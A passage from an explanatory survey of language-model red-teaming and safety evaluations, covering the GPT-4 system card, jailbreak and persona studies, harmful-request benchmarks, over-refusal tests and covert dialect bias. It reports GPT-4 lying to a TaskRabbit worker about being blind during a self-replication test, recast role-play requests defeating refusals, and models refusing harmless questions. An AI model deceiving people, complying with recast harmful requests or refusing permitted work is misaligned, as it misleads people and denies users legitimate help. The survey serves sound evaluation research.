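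The testers gave mixed accounts. Kahn told Gaulkin that she "didn't think it was that scary" and that the model was just another tool for malicious people, who would exist without it. But she told Murgia that she hadn't expected such detailed instructions when she asked about cyberattacks on military systems. Her two statements are compatible because an answer can be surprisingly detailed without giving an attacker much new information.

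Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, was more worried. He told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon. He had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, and it found a place that could make the compound. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement in the system card that testers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances, though the extra tools may explain the difference. The card also describes a tester who linked GPT-4 to software for searching the literature and planning chemical syntheses, started from a harmless leukaemia drug and found similar chemicals for sale. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the tester received the order at home.

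White's account shows that a model can do more with tools than without them. It leaves open whether his compound would have worked, because a suggested compound still has to be made and tested. White is also a computational chemist, so a layperson might not have got as far.

### Phishing and other deception

Social engineering means tricking people into giving up information or access, often through phishing emails that appear to come from someone they trust. OpenAI's testers concluded that GPT-4 did not, on its own, improve on the tools attackers already had. It was bad at factual tasks such as listing targets, and it couldn't make good use of recent information. But it wrote realistic messages when the tester supplied the background. One expert used it to draft targeted emails to a company's employees.

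GPT-4 therefore did the writing part well, as it did with propaganda. In hacking itself, it could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them.

The best-known deception in the system card came from a test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without human help. The Alignment Research Center, a research group with early access, ran the test. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model said no and claimed to have a vision impairment, a lie it had not been specifically told to tell, and the worker helped. The group found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources, but did not test the final version.

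### How much the safeguards changed

The testers' examples don't show how often GPT-4 gave unacceptable answers, so OpenAI also ran automated tests. It gave models prompts meant to elicit prohibited content, then used software and human reviewers to classify the answers. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. If GPT-3.5 had answered 40 of 100 such requests, GPT-4 would have answered about seven. GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often than GPT-3.5 on sensitive requests, such as those about medical advice or self-harm.

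A third test used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Like Anthropic's earlier fixed prompts, these fragments don't test how a model handles someone who keeps trying to get harmful output.

These are large improvements, but they don't measure the effect of GPT-4's safety training alone, because they compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, a weaker model that had its own RLHF training. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would have had to give the same tests to GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch, but it published only selected pairs of answers from those models.

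TruthfulQA tests whether a model makes false statements by asking questions with tempting wrong answers, such as common sayings that aren't true. Base GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF version did much better. OpenAI puts the accuracy at around 60%, up from 30% for an earlier version. This suggests that the later training made a real difference, though OpenAI did not check whether the test's questions had appeared in that training.

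OpenAI claims that bad behaviour became harder to elicit, and the figures support this for the kinds of prompts it tested. But it calls the safeguards "brittle in some cases", and the system card includes reworded requests that drew racist and misogynist text from GPT-4-launch.

### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI chose the published examples to illustrate particular risks, and warns that some took more than a single plain request to produce. Readers therefore can't tell from them whether a typical attempt would have succeeded.

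The choice of testers also affected what they found. OpenAI acknowledges that the testers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that this probably influenced how they tested the model's politics and values. It also says that its way of finding researchers favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies. With only one African tester, the exercise could easily have missed prejudices that are obvious to people in Lagos or Cairo.

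Outsiders can't check much of this, because OpenAI ran the exercise and decided what to publish. The section on weapons contains few specific examples. Sarah Shoker, who led that work at OpenAI, said the aim was "informing good-faith readers without informing bad actors". This is a good reason to withhold dangerous answers, but readers then have to rely on OpenAI's account of how dangerous they were. Burden told Gaulkin that internal testing can pressure an organisation to hide problems. But he also praised the card as unusually extensive, and it includes much that is unflattering to OpenAI.

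Some testers also thought the exercise was too narrow. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, who tested whether GPT-4 could assist with crimes, told Murgia that systems behave differently once people use them in earnest. She wanted a public register of incidents. Aviv Ovadya, a researcher at Harvard, argued that testing a model for faults does little for the institutions its misuse could damage. In an interview with McCarty Carino (*GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*), he proposed giving early access to people who build defences, such as tools that detect fraud. Röttger raised the question of "awful but lawful" content, where private companies decide what a model may say with little outside oversight. More red-teaming can't settle what should be allowed, because testers can only report what a model says.

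### Expert testing in later system cards

OpenAI expanded this testing for GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can converse by voice. It used more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes four phases of testing between early March and late June 2024, on versions at different stages of safety training. The wider range of countries and languages partly corrects the Western bias of the GPT-4 exercise. OpenAI also turned the risks testers found into structured measurements that it could repeat on other versions.

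Repeatable tests are prominent in OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-4.5. They include public and internal tests for disallowed content, fairness between demographic groups, invented facts and dangerous capabilities. OpenAI compares the model's results on disallowed content with those of the earlier models GPT-4o and o1, and says this work builds on what it learned from outside red-teaming of previous models. Experts can find faults that nobody had thought to look for, and fixed tests can then measure how common those faults are and whether the next model still has them.

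The language problem that Pakzad found in GPT-4 persists. She later developed multilingual safety tests as a Mozilla Foundation fellow. According to *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai blog post that draws on her work, models still often give different, worse or even contradictory answers depending on the language of the question. The filters that developers put around a model are often language models too, so they may have the same weakness.

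## Fixed sets of harmful requests

Testers who improvise rarely make the same requests, so researchers who want to compare models fairly give each one the same fixed list. Academics began testing ChatGPT this way within weeks of its release. The first lists had about a hundred requests, and by the end of 2023 some had thousands.

### An early academic test of ChatGPT

In *Red teaming ChatGPT via Jailbreaking* (2023), Zhuo, Huang and colleagues tested the 15 December 2022 version of ChatGPT. They collected 305,701 tweets about ChatGPT from that month and sorted users' ethical concerns into four themes: bias, toxicity, reliability and robustness (giving consistent answers when a question is reworded). For each theme, they ran standard benchmarks, which are public question sets with an agreed scoring method, and then small tests of their own.

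ChatGPT did well on the benchmarks. To measure toxicity, the team had it continue sentence fragments from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude or hateful. Of ChatGPT's continuations, 0.5% counted as toxic, compared with 0.7% and 0.9% for two other language models. When OpenAI later used the same set to evaluate GPT-4, its figure for GPT-3.5, the series ChatGPT belongs to, was more than ten times as high. The two studies may have used different versions of the model or different cut-offs for toxicity, so neither figure is very informative outside its own study.

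ChatGPT correctly answered 90% of the questions in BBQ, a bias benchmark about people from different social groups, compared with 88% for InstructGPT and 39% for GPT-3. ChatGPT also had the lowest bias on three of four measures in BOLD, which has models complete sentences about people. Zhuo and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT may be less biased than earlier models.

BBQ also has a bias score, which gives less support to their conclusion. The score is zero for an unbiased model, positive for one whose answers follow stereotypes and negative for one whose answers go against them. On questions that contained enough information to answer, ChatGPT scored −0.215, InstructGPT −0.168 and GPT-3 −0.133. The team treated the lowest score as the best, but ChatGPT's score was the furthest from zero.

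In its own tests, the team asked ChatGPT for 100 programs, each meant to decide from a person's age, race and gender whether they had a particular occupation. The team judged 87% of the programs biased. One classified only Asian women and African American men as doctors. When the team told ChatGPT that its programs were biased and asked for unbiased ones, 31% were still biased.

The original request almost forces a biased answer, because no fair program could identify a doctor from those three facts. The 87% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT writes biased code for ordinary users. The 31% figure is more worrying, because the user had already pointed out the problem.

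ChatGPT's answers could also depend on the language of the question. When the team asked which country owns Kunashir, an island that Russia controls and Japan claims, ChatGPT named Japan when asked in Japanese and Russia when asked in Russian. It mentioned the dispute only when asked in English. In 50 conversations on socially sensitive topics, its replies agreed with the dataset's labels 92% of the time.

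ChatGPT correctly answered 63% of the multiple-choice questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, compared with 63% for InstructGPT and 23% for GPT-3. The team then had ChatGPT answer 100 TruthfulQA questions in its own words, and three team members found falsehoods in 24 of the answers. One answer repeated the common misconception that the red of a matador's cape angers the bull.

### Direct and recast requests

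ChatGPT also did well on the robustness benchmarks. Misspellings, odd formatting and small changes of meaning lowered its accuracy by at most 0.7% when it classified film reviews or answered yes-or-no questions, a much smaller effect than that of rewording a harmful request.

Two of the researchers wrote 100 requests for help with things they considered unsafe, unethical or illegal, such as selling drugs or stealing from a parent. ChatGPT answered only 2 when they asked directly, but it answered 95 of the other 98 after they recast them. Recasting also made ChatGPT more likely to produce toxic language. When the team recast requests for such language as role-play, Perspective API rated 42 of 43 answers as toxic.

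A difference this large isn't due to chance. If the 100 requests were a random sample of similar ones, the true rate would probably lie between 0.2% and 7% for direct requests and between 91% and 99% for recast requests. But two people made up the requests, so they were not a random sample, and other people might have thought of requests that ChatGPT answered more or less readily.

The same two authors judged the answers and, unlike the raters in Anthropic's experiment, agreed on every one. Their task was easier because they only had to decide whether ChatGPT had responded to the request. Two people who design a test together are also likely to share assumptions about what counts as a response.

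Their criterion is also a poor measure of danger, because an answer to a recast request counts if it complies in form, even when it contains nothing a criminal could use. The result is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT gave useful help with 95 crimes, though it is good evidence that its refusals depended heavily on the form of the request.

Zhuo and colleagues also warn that repeating their test could give different results, because OpenAI had not disclosed ChatGPT's settings and may have released three versions within two months. They add that some of the benchmark questions may have been in the model's training data, which would make its good scores less impressive.

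### Larger sets

In *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a much larger set of 8,881 Chinese prompts. Crowd workers wrote the prompts and earned double pay for any that produced an unsafe answer. Eight groups of prompts cover ordinary risks such as insults, discrimination, crime and mental health. Another six contain more deliberate attempts to get an unsafe answer, which the team calls instruction attacks. The team published about a quarter of the prompts and kept the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test.

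The team tested 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT series and several Chinese models. InstructGPT judged whether each answer was safe, because ChatGPT sometimes refused to judge. A model's overall score is its average share of safe answers across the 14 groups, which are weighted equally even though they range from 162 to 1,070 prompts.

ChatGPT scored 98.4% on the public prompts. Two versions of ChatGLM, a Chinese chat model, scored about 97%, and the original GPT-3 scored 43%. ChatGPT did worst on politically sensitive topics, where both versions of ChatGLM beat it. The team doesn't report how often InstructGPT's judgements matched those of people, and some of the models InstructGPT judged were also InstructGPT models, so small differences in the ranking aren't very reliable.

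On the leaderboard published by Sun and colleagues, the six highest-scoring of the 12 models were less safe under instruction attacks than on ordinary prompts, but the other six were safer under attack. This contradicts the paper's claim that every model was less safe under attack. BLOOM, a base model, gave safe answers to 36% of the ordinary prompts and 49% of the attacks. A likely explanation is that getting around safety training makes little difference to a model that has hardly any. Some attacks also require the model to follow a complicated instruction, which a weak model may fail to do.

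Fixed sets also reflect what their creators consider unsafe. *ChineseSafe* (2024), a collection of 205,034 examples, follows the rules for content moderation on the Chinese internet. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) used another set in which "violation of values" is one of five areas. A model could do badly on such a set by discussing a subject that would be unremarkable elsewhere.

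*Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested six models on 939 English questions. GPT-4 drafted the questions, and the researchers rewrote or removed any that a responsible model could simply answer. The questions cover 12 kinds of harm, including illegal activities, bad medical advice and emotional dependence on a chatbot. Three people read all 5,634 answers. They generally counted an answer as safe if the model refused, disputed the question's assumptions, or gave general advice with a suitable disclaimer.

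LLaMA-2, a model from Meta, gave only 3 harmful answers out of 939 (0.3%). ChatGPT gave 14, Anthropic's Claude 16, GPT-4 23, the open model Vicuna 52 and ChatGLM2 85 (9.1%). ChatGPT did better than GPT-4 even though OpenAI had found GPT-4 far less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The difference of nine answers could easily be chance, and the questions also include milder problems than OpenAI's tests did. For example, all three of LLaMA-2's harmful answers sounded too human and might encourage people to rely on the model.

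A model that refused every request would score better than all six models, as Wang and colleagues point out, so LLaMA-2's score doesn't show that it was the best assistant.

### Over-refusal

Röttger, who had been one of OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-4, published *XSTest* with Kirk and other colleagues in 2023 to catch models that refuse too much. The set includes 250 questions that resemble unsafe ones but are safe, such as where to buy a can of coke, how to kill weeds or how to build a weapon in Minecraft. Another 200 are unsafe versions, most of them made by changing a few words. A model therefore can't do well on both groups by always answering or always refusing.

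The team tested GPT-4, the largest Llama 2 chat model and a small model from the French company Mistral. They ran the Llama and Mistral models with and without a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. These system prompts told the model to be safe. Three authors classified the answers by hand, with two reading each one. A partial refusal both refuses and answers, for example by lecturing about violence and then giving tips for killing time at an airport.

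| Model | Safe questions refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, with safety prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2, without | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral, with safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Mistral, without | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

With its safety prompt, Llama 2 refused 24 of the 25 questions about violence in games, sports and other harmless settings, and partly refused the other. It often identified the setting but still refused. Meta stopped recommending the prompt after Röttger and colleagues described this behaviour in an early draft and others made similar complaints.

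Mistral had the opposite fault. Without a safety prompt, it almost never refused a safe question, but it fully answered most of the unsafe ones. Adding the prompt prevented most of these unsafe answers but also made the model refuse more safe questions. Even with the prompt, Mistral refused to justify discrimination against some groups but readily justified it against others.

GPT-4 struck the best balance between refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. Most of the safe questions it refused were about private details of fictional characters. It refused 13 of those 25 questions. Röttger and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have accepted some unnecessary refusals of this kind to protect the privacy of real people.

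The team believes the models had learned to react to particular words. If "killing" appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, a model could learn to refuse whenever it sees the word, whatever the sentence means. This would explain why Llama 2 refused more safe questions than the Mistral model, even though it was ten times the size and generally more capable. The team could not check the explanation directly because neither company had published its training data. If it is right, it could also help explain why recast requests succeed, since a harmful request can avoid the words a model has learned to refuse.

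XSTest is limited to short English questions asked without any earlier conversation. People really ask some of these questions, but others, such as why white grapes should not have children, are very unlikely to come up.

### Current models

Recent models do so well on the older sets that the results hardly distinguish them. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of XSTest's safe questions. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of direct harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 still had high harmless response rates and refused very few harmless requests.

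These numbers come from different lists, so they can't be compared directly with the 2023 results. But the December 2022 version of ChatGPT had already refused 98 of Zhuo's 100 direct requests, so a high refusal rate on direct requests was never much evidence of how a model would respond to recast ones.

A model can also score lower when the list of requests changes. Anthropic added a category on illegal and controlled substances when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card, the model gave harmful answers in more than 25% of those tests, compared with under 5% for the earlier Opus 4.6. This accounted for almost all of the drop in the overall harmless response rate, from 99.27% for Opus 4.6 to 97.84% for Mythos Preview.

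Over-refusal remains common on harder sets and specialised subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models with biology requests at several levels of risk. Refusal rates on the whole set ranged from 0.6% to 94.9%, and three models refused more than half of the requests designed as legitimate research questions. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77% of these legitimate questions, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4%. GPT-5.5's refusals do not seem to track risk, since it refused 58% of the legitimate questions but only 52% of the borderline requests.

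Some of these refusals may be deliberate caution about biological weapons, just as some of GPT-4's refusals may have been deliberate caution about privacy. Developers still seem to reduce one kind of error, answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, by accepting more of the other. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity-related coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

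Some refusals come from a separate filter rather than the model. In the experiments in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Claude Opus 5 gave no answer to 23.6% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, a more difficult test of over-refusal. A filter had blocked nearly three-quarters of the unanswered prompts before they reached the model. A tester who records only whether an answer arrived would wrongly attribute these blocks to the model's training.

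### How the judge changes the result

Reading thousands of answers takes a long time, so researchers usually have software decide which ones count as harmful or as refusals.

Röttger and colleagues tried two automatic methods of detecting refusals in their XSTest answers. The simpler one classifies an answer as a refusal if it opens with a typical phrase such as "I'm sorry". It classified 13.2% of GPT-4's answers to safe questions as refusals, while people classified 8.4% as full or partial refusals. One misclassified answer began by expressing sympathy for the death of the user's hamster.

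The other method used GPT-4 as the judge. It classified 85% of the answers that Llama 2 with the safety prompt gave to unsafe questions as refusals, whereas people classified 99.5% as full refusals. GPT-4 also declined to classify 11 of Mistral's answers because they were so harmful, so the researchers counted these as compliance by hand. On the safe questions, both methods ranked the models in the same order as people did. The researchers write that this is true without limiting it to the safe questions, but on the unsafe ones GPT-4 scored its own refusal rate at 88%, above Llama 2's.

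High accuracy can also be misleading when harmful answers are rare. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people on 98.4% of the Do-Not-Answer responses, but only 193 of the 5,634 responses were harmful, so a judge that called everything harmless would have been right 96.6% of the time.

Newer judges make similar mistakes. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used a recent OpenAI model to classify responses to 100 unsafe prompts. Anthropic's models often directed the user to support services instead of complying or plainly refusing. The judge counted these responses as engaging with the request, so the models' refusal rates looked low.

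*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and then compared eight automatic judges that such papers use, to find out how much the choice of judge matters. Of the papers, 66 reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the judging model to decide what was harmful.

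For the comparison, the team used AdvBench, the set of 520 harmful requests that the reviewed papers reused most. They tried two kinds of attack on two Meta models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion). One author labelled all 1,040 answers from the first attack by hand. By her labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3, a difference that chance could easily explain.

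The eight judges gave success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, both for the same 520 answers by Llama 3. Of the 1,040 answers in total, all eight judges rejected 918 and accepted 10, and they disagreed on the other 112. The author had labelled only 48 answers as successes, and 39 of those were among the 112. When an attack rarely works, a few dozen doubtful answers can determine the measured success rate.

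Two judges ranked the models in opposite orders. One was the HarmBench classifier, a model trained to decide whether an answer carries out a particular harmful request. The other was OpenAI Moderation, a filter that flags harmful text. The counts below follow from Wan and colleagues' figures. A false alarm is an answer that the judge counted as a success but the author did not.

| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
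|---|---|---|
| Successes by the author's labels | 22 (4.2%) | 26 (5.0%) |
| HarmBench classifier | 17 found + 6 false alarms = 23 (4.4%) | 10 found + 0 false alarms = 10 (1.9%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7 found + 11 false alarms = 18 (3.5%) | 6 found + 34 false alarms = 40 (7.7%) |

The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer because it missed 16 of that model's 26 harmful answers, but only five of Llama 2's. Fourteen of the 16 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. The classifier counts only unambiguous examples of what the request asked for.

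OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look less safe, mostly by mistaking refusals for harmful answers. Of its 34 false alarms, 32 were refusals, mainly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It checks the answer without the request, so a refusal that mentions a bomb can trigger it. It also has no category for misinformation and missed most of the harmful answers from both models. Because of the false alarms, its rate for Llama 3 was the highest in the comparison, even though it found only 6 of the 26 harmful answers.

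The difference between the models in OpenAI Moderation's results remained statistically significant after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. But a significance test accounts only for chance and doesn't correct mistakes in how the outputs were judged.

The success rate also depends on the cut-off for counting an answer as harmful. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting every rating of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s, as some papers do, gave 1.3%. A researcher who chose the cut-off after seeing the ratings could change the result by this much.

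Some disagreements between judges are about what harm means and have no correct resolution. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand their victim's underwear. Two judges flagged it as violent, and two others treated it as a parody. The model had done roughly what the request asked, but nobody would believe the story. Wan and colleagues distinguish compliance (whether the model did what it was told) from consequence (whether the answer could plausibly cause harm). Their rule depends on the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, an answer with steps towards the goal counts as harmful even if the steps would not work, whereas fake news has to be believable enough to do damage.

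Another team could reasonably choose a different rule. The labels also come from one person, who notes that she could not always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. Wan and colleagues therefore treat the labels as a reference point rather than the truth. They recommend that researchers state their criterion for harm, check the judge against a small set of hand-labelled answers, and use more than one judge when comparing models.

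Large differences depend much less on the choice of judge. The second attack's success rate was at least 58 percentage points higher than the first's on each model, whichever of the eight judges was used. Zhuo and colleagues found an even larger jump, from 2 of 100 direct requests to 95 of 98 recast ones, so ordinary judging errors are unlikely to explain it. But they counted compliance, and a judge looking for plausible consequences might have accepted far fewer of the 95.

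## Experiments on insulting, discriminatory and one-sided text

Discrimination can be harder to spot than an insult in a model's answer, because it may appear only when a researcher compares how the model treats two people. OpenAI tested InstructGPT for both in early 2022 and found that training had made the model less insulting under some conditions, but no less biased.

### Following instructions in both directions

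Ouyang and colleagues had InstructGPT and GPT-3 continue sentence fragments from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations with Perspective API. When the team added an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Contractors also rated continuations of 1,729 fragments, with and without the respectful instruction, and their ratings showed the same pattern.

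All three results make sense if the training mainly taught InstructGPT to follow instructions. GPT-3, a base model, responds only weakly to requests for politeness or abuse, while InstructGPT responds more strongly to both. This lets a company make a product more polite, but it also lets a malicious user get worse insults than a base model would write.

A low toxicity score can also come from a poor answer. The version of InstructGPT with instruction tuning but no RLHF was the least toxic, but its continuations fitted the fragments worst and the contractors liked them least. The team suspects that many of its continuations were very short or broken.

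To measure bias, the team used pairs of sentences that differ in a detail such as gender. If the model gives one sentence a share p of the pair's probability and the other 1 − p, then

entropy = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

An even split between the two sentences gives 1 bit of entropy, the maximum, and counts as unbiased. A 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits. InstructGPT scored about the same as GPT-3, and its entropy fell when the team told it to be respectful, so by this measure it became more biased. But entropy doesn't show which sentence the model prefers, so a model that always favoured the less stereotypical one would also count as biased. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the bias and suggest that the instruction made the model more certain of its choices, whether or not they were stereotypical.

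Developers have since trained models to refuse explicit requests for abuse, so a current model would probably not repeat InstructGPT's behaviour when told to be toxic. This training may not remove bias, which can appear without such a request.

### ChatGPT with a persona

Developers who build on ChatGPT can give it a persona through the system prompt. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) assigned 90 personas to the March 2023 version. Most were historical or public figures, including dictators, journalists and athletes. The others were common names from six countries and plain descriptions such as "a good person".

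The team asked each persona about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions, races and professions, and had it continue 2,000 fragments from RealToxicityPrompts. This produced 504,450 texts, which Perspective API scored for toxicity from 0 to 1. ChatGPT answered each request about a subject five times, and the team kept only the highest score, so its averages are closer to the worst answer than to a typical one. The team also measured how often ChatGPT answered requests for toxic text instead of refusing.

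| Persona | Average toxicity score | Requests for toxic text answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 94% |

The highest average score, almost six times the score without a persona, came from telling ChatGPT to be a terrible person and then, in most of the tests, asking it to say something bad. The same obedience had made InstructGPT more toxic on request, but OpenAI had since trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests. Without a persona, ChatGPT declined 87% of requests for toxic text, so the persona appears to have weakened its refusals as well as changed its style.

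ChatGPT could produce toxic answers even when the user meant no harm. When the team asked for a comment on a subject, without asking for a negative one, more than 8% of the answers scored above 0.5 for toxicity. A company that had its chatbot imitate a famous boxer for fun could find it insulting customers. ChatGPT's answers also tended to be more toxic when it imitated people whom an earlier OpenAI model had rated as bad (a correlation of 0.7). It was therefore partly imitating people's reputations, which could be unfair to them.

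Averaged over all personas, answers about sexual orientations had the highest toxicity score (0.33), followed by those about genders (0.31), while answers about races scored 0.22. Answers about bisexual and asexual people were more toxic than those about heterosexual people, as one might expect from online abuse. This pattern was partly reversed for race and gender. Answers about Northern Europeans averaged 0.29 and those about Africans 0.10, and answers about men and non-binary people were more toxic than those about women. Dictator personas were especially hostile to former colonial powers.

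Deshpande and colleagues suggest that biased feedback during RLHF caused the reversal. Contractors may have penalised insults to some groups more consistently than insults to others. This is plausible, but the team didn't test the model without RLHF, so they couldn't separate the effect of the feedback from the effects of the personas or the training text.

The sixfold rise was measured on one model in one month. Newer models refuse nearly all direct requests for harmful text in their developers' tests, but those tests don't show how a persona would affect the models' output, so they neither confirm nor refute the result.

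### Uneven refusals

ChatGPT's refusals could also change from one day to the next. In *It Was Smart for an AI*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Gaumond and Wittes (2023) describe asking it for a song on a sexist theme. It refused or wrote feminist anthems until the seventh prompt, when it produced lyrics about a woman who couldn't keep up with men, though even these ended by encouraging her. The next morning, every attempt ended in encouragement again. About a month later, the pair got material so offensive that they chose not to print one piece of it in full.

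The pair guessed that OpenAI had adjusted the model overnight. That is possible, but ChatGPT's answers also vary by chance, and a handful of conversations is too few to tell the two apart. The test shows only that a few refusals are poor evidence that ChatGPT will keep refusing.

The pair also found a case where caution made an answer worse. They asked ChatGPT for a story about a German train driver in 1942, then repeatedly asked who his passengers were. It listed soldiers, evacuees and workers but never mentioned Jews being taken to the camps. The pair blamed its restrictions on hateful content, which would mean that a safeguard against antisemitism led ChatGPT to leave out victims of the Holocaust.

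Refusals by newer models still depend on details that should make no difference. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Haq and Saldías asked two open models, one from Google and one from Alibaba, to complete Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Both models refused more often when the user had said they were Black. Because the sentences came from an encyclopaedia, many of these refusals were probably over-refusals. The refusal rate also differed between users who stated their identity and users whose wording implied it, which fits the idea that models learn to react to particular words.

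Models may also give some users worse answers. Haq and Saldías describe earlier work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who attached short biographies to factual questions for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3. All three models were less accurate when the biography described someone who had little education, spoke English poorly or lived outside the United States. They also refused to answer these users more often and were more often condescending to them.

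### Dialect and covert prejudice

A model can treat people unequally without writing anything hostile. For example, ChatGPT wrote programs that guessed people's occupations from their race and gender. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed early experiment on this kind of discrimination. It tested whether models judge people differently for writing in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

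The design comes from a 1960 technique in linguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two languages or dialects. Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" instead. The team put each version into a sentence such as "a person who says … tends to be" and measured the probability that the model gave to various next words. For a matched pair, the association of a word with the dialect is

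association = log (probability after the dialect version / probability after the standard version).

The team averaged this over all the pairs. A positive score means the model links the word more strongly with the dialect. The prompts never mention race, and both versions mean the same thing, so only the wording could cause a difference. Because people who speak different dialects also tend to write about different things, the team repeated the tests with 2,000 unrelated tweets in each variety. The results were similar. The figures below combine both sets and cover 12 versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

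The team first compared the models' associations with surveys of American stereotypes about Black people from 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. The adjectives that the models linked most strongly with the dialect were closest to those in the 1933 survey, but even more negative. They included words for laziness and ignorance. When the team asked openly about African Americans, the answers were far more positive. GPT-4's five strongest adjectives for African Americans were all positive, including "brilliant" and "ambitious", while its five strongest for speakers of the dialect were all negative.

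The team had the models match speakers with 84 occupations. On average, every model was less likely to link a speaker of the dialect with a job at all. The occupations least associated with the dialect, such as professor and economist, mostly required a degree, while cook, soldier and guard were among the most associated. Association with the dialect explained about 19% of the variation in the occupations' prestige.

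The team then described trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. In the first experiment, the charge was an unspecified crime. In the second, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the model had to choose between a life sentence and death.

| Outcome the model preferred | African American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% |
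| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The gap between the columns is informative because dialect should make no difference. For convictions, it appeared in every model tested. For death sentences, it appeared in every model family except T5, where one version went against the trend but the larger ones followed it. The overall rates mean little because a model that must choose a verdict from a tweet has no good reason to choose either one. They do not estimate what would happen in a court, where a judge would have evidence.

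Hofmann and colleagues found that a general bias against unusual English could not adequately explain the stereotypes. They tested this with Appalachian English, another stigmatised American dialect, and with texts containing random errors. Individual features of African American English also triggered the stereotypes, and texts with more of these features triggered them more strongly.

### What RLHF changed

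To examine the effect of training with human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had no such training. They rated the favourability of each model's strongest adjectives from −2 to 2. When the prompt named African Americans, favourability rose from −0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5. When only the dialect differed, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that chance could explain. The −0.22 comes from the team's preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). The journal text omits the minus sign, but only the negative figure fits the reported test statistic.

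The team concludes that human feedback teaches models to hide their racism on the surface. The evidence partly supports this, since open prejudice fell while covert prejudice did not measurably fall, and the gap between them grew. But OpenAI had also instruction-tuned GPT-3.5, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that tuning from the effect of RLHF. The team also used only nine prompts per model, too few to rule out a small drop in covert prejudice. It overstates its results when it writes that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, because its own test found no significant difference in strength.

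Larger models followed a similar pattern, processing African American English better and expressing less open prejudice but more covert prejudice. Their greater familiarity with the dialect therefore didn't make them fairer to people who use it.

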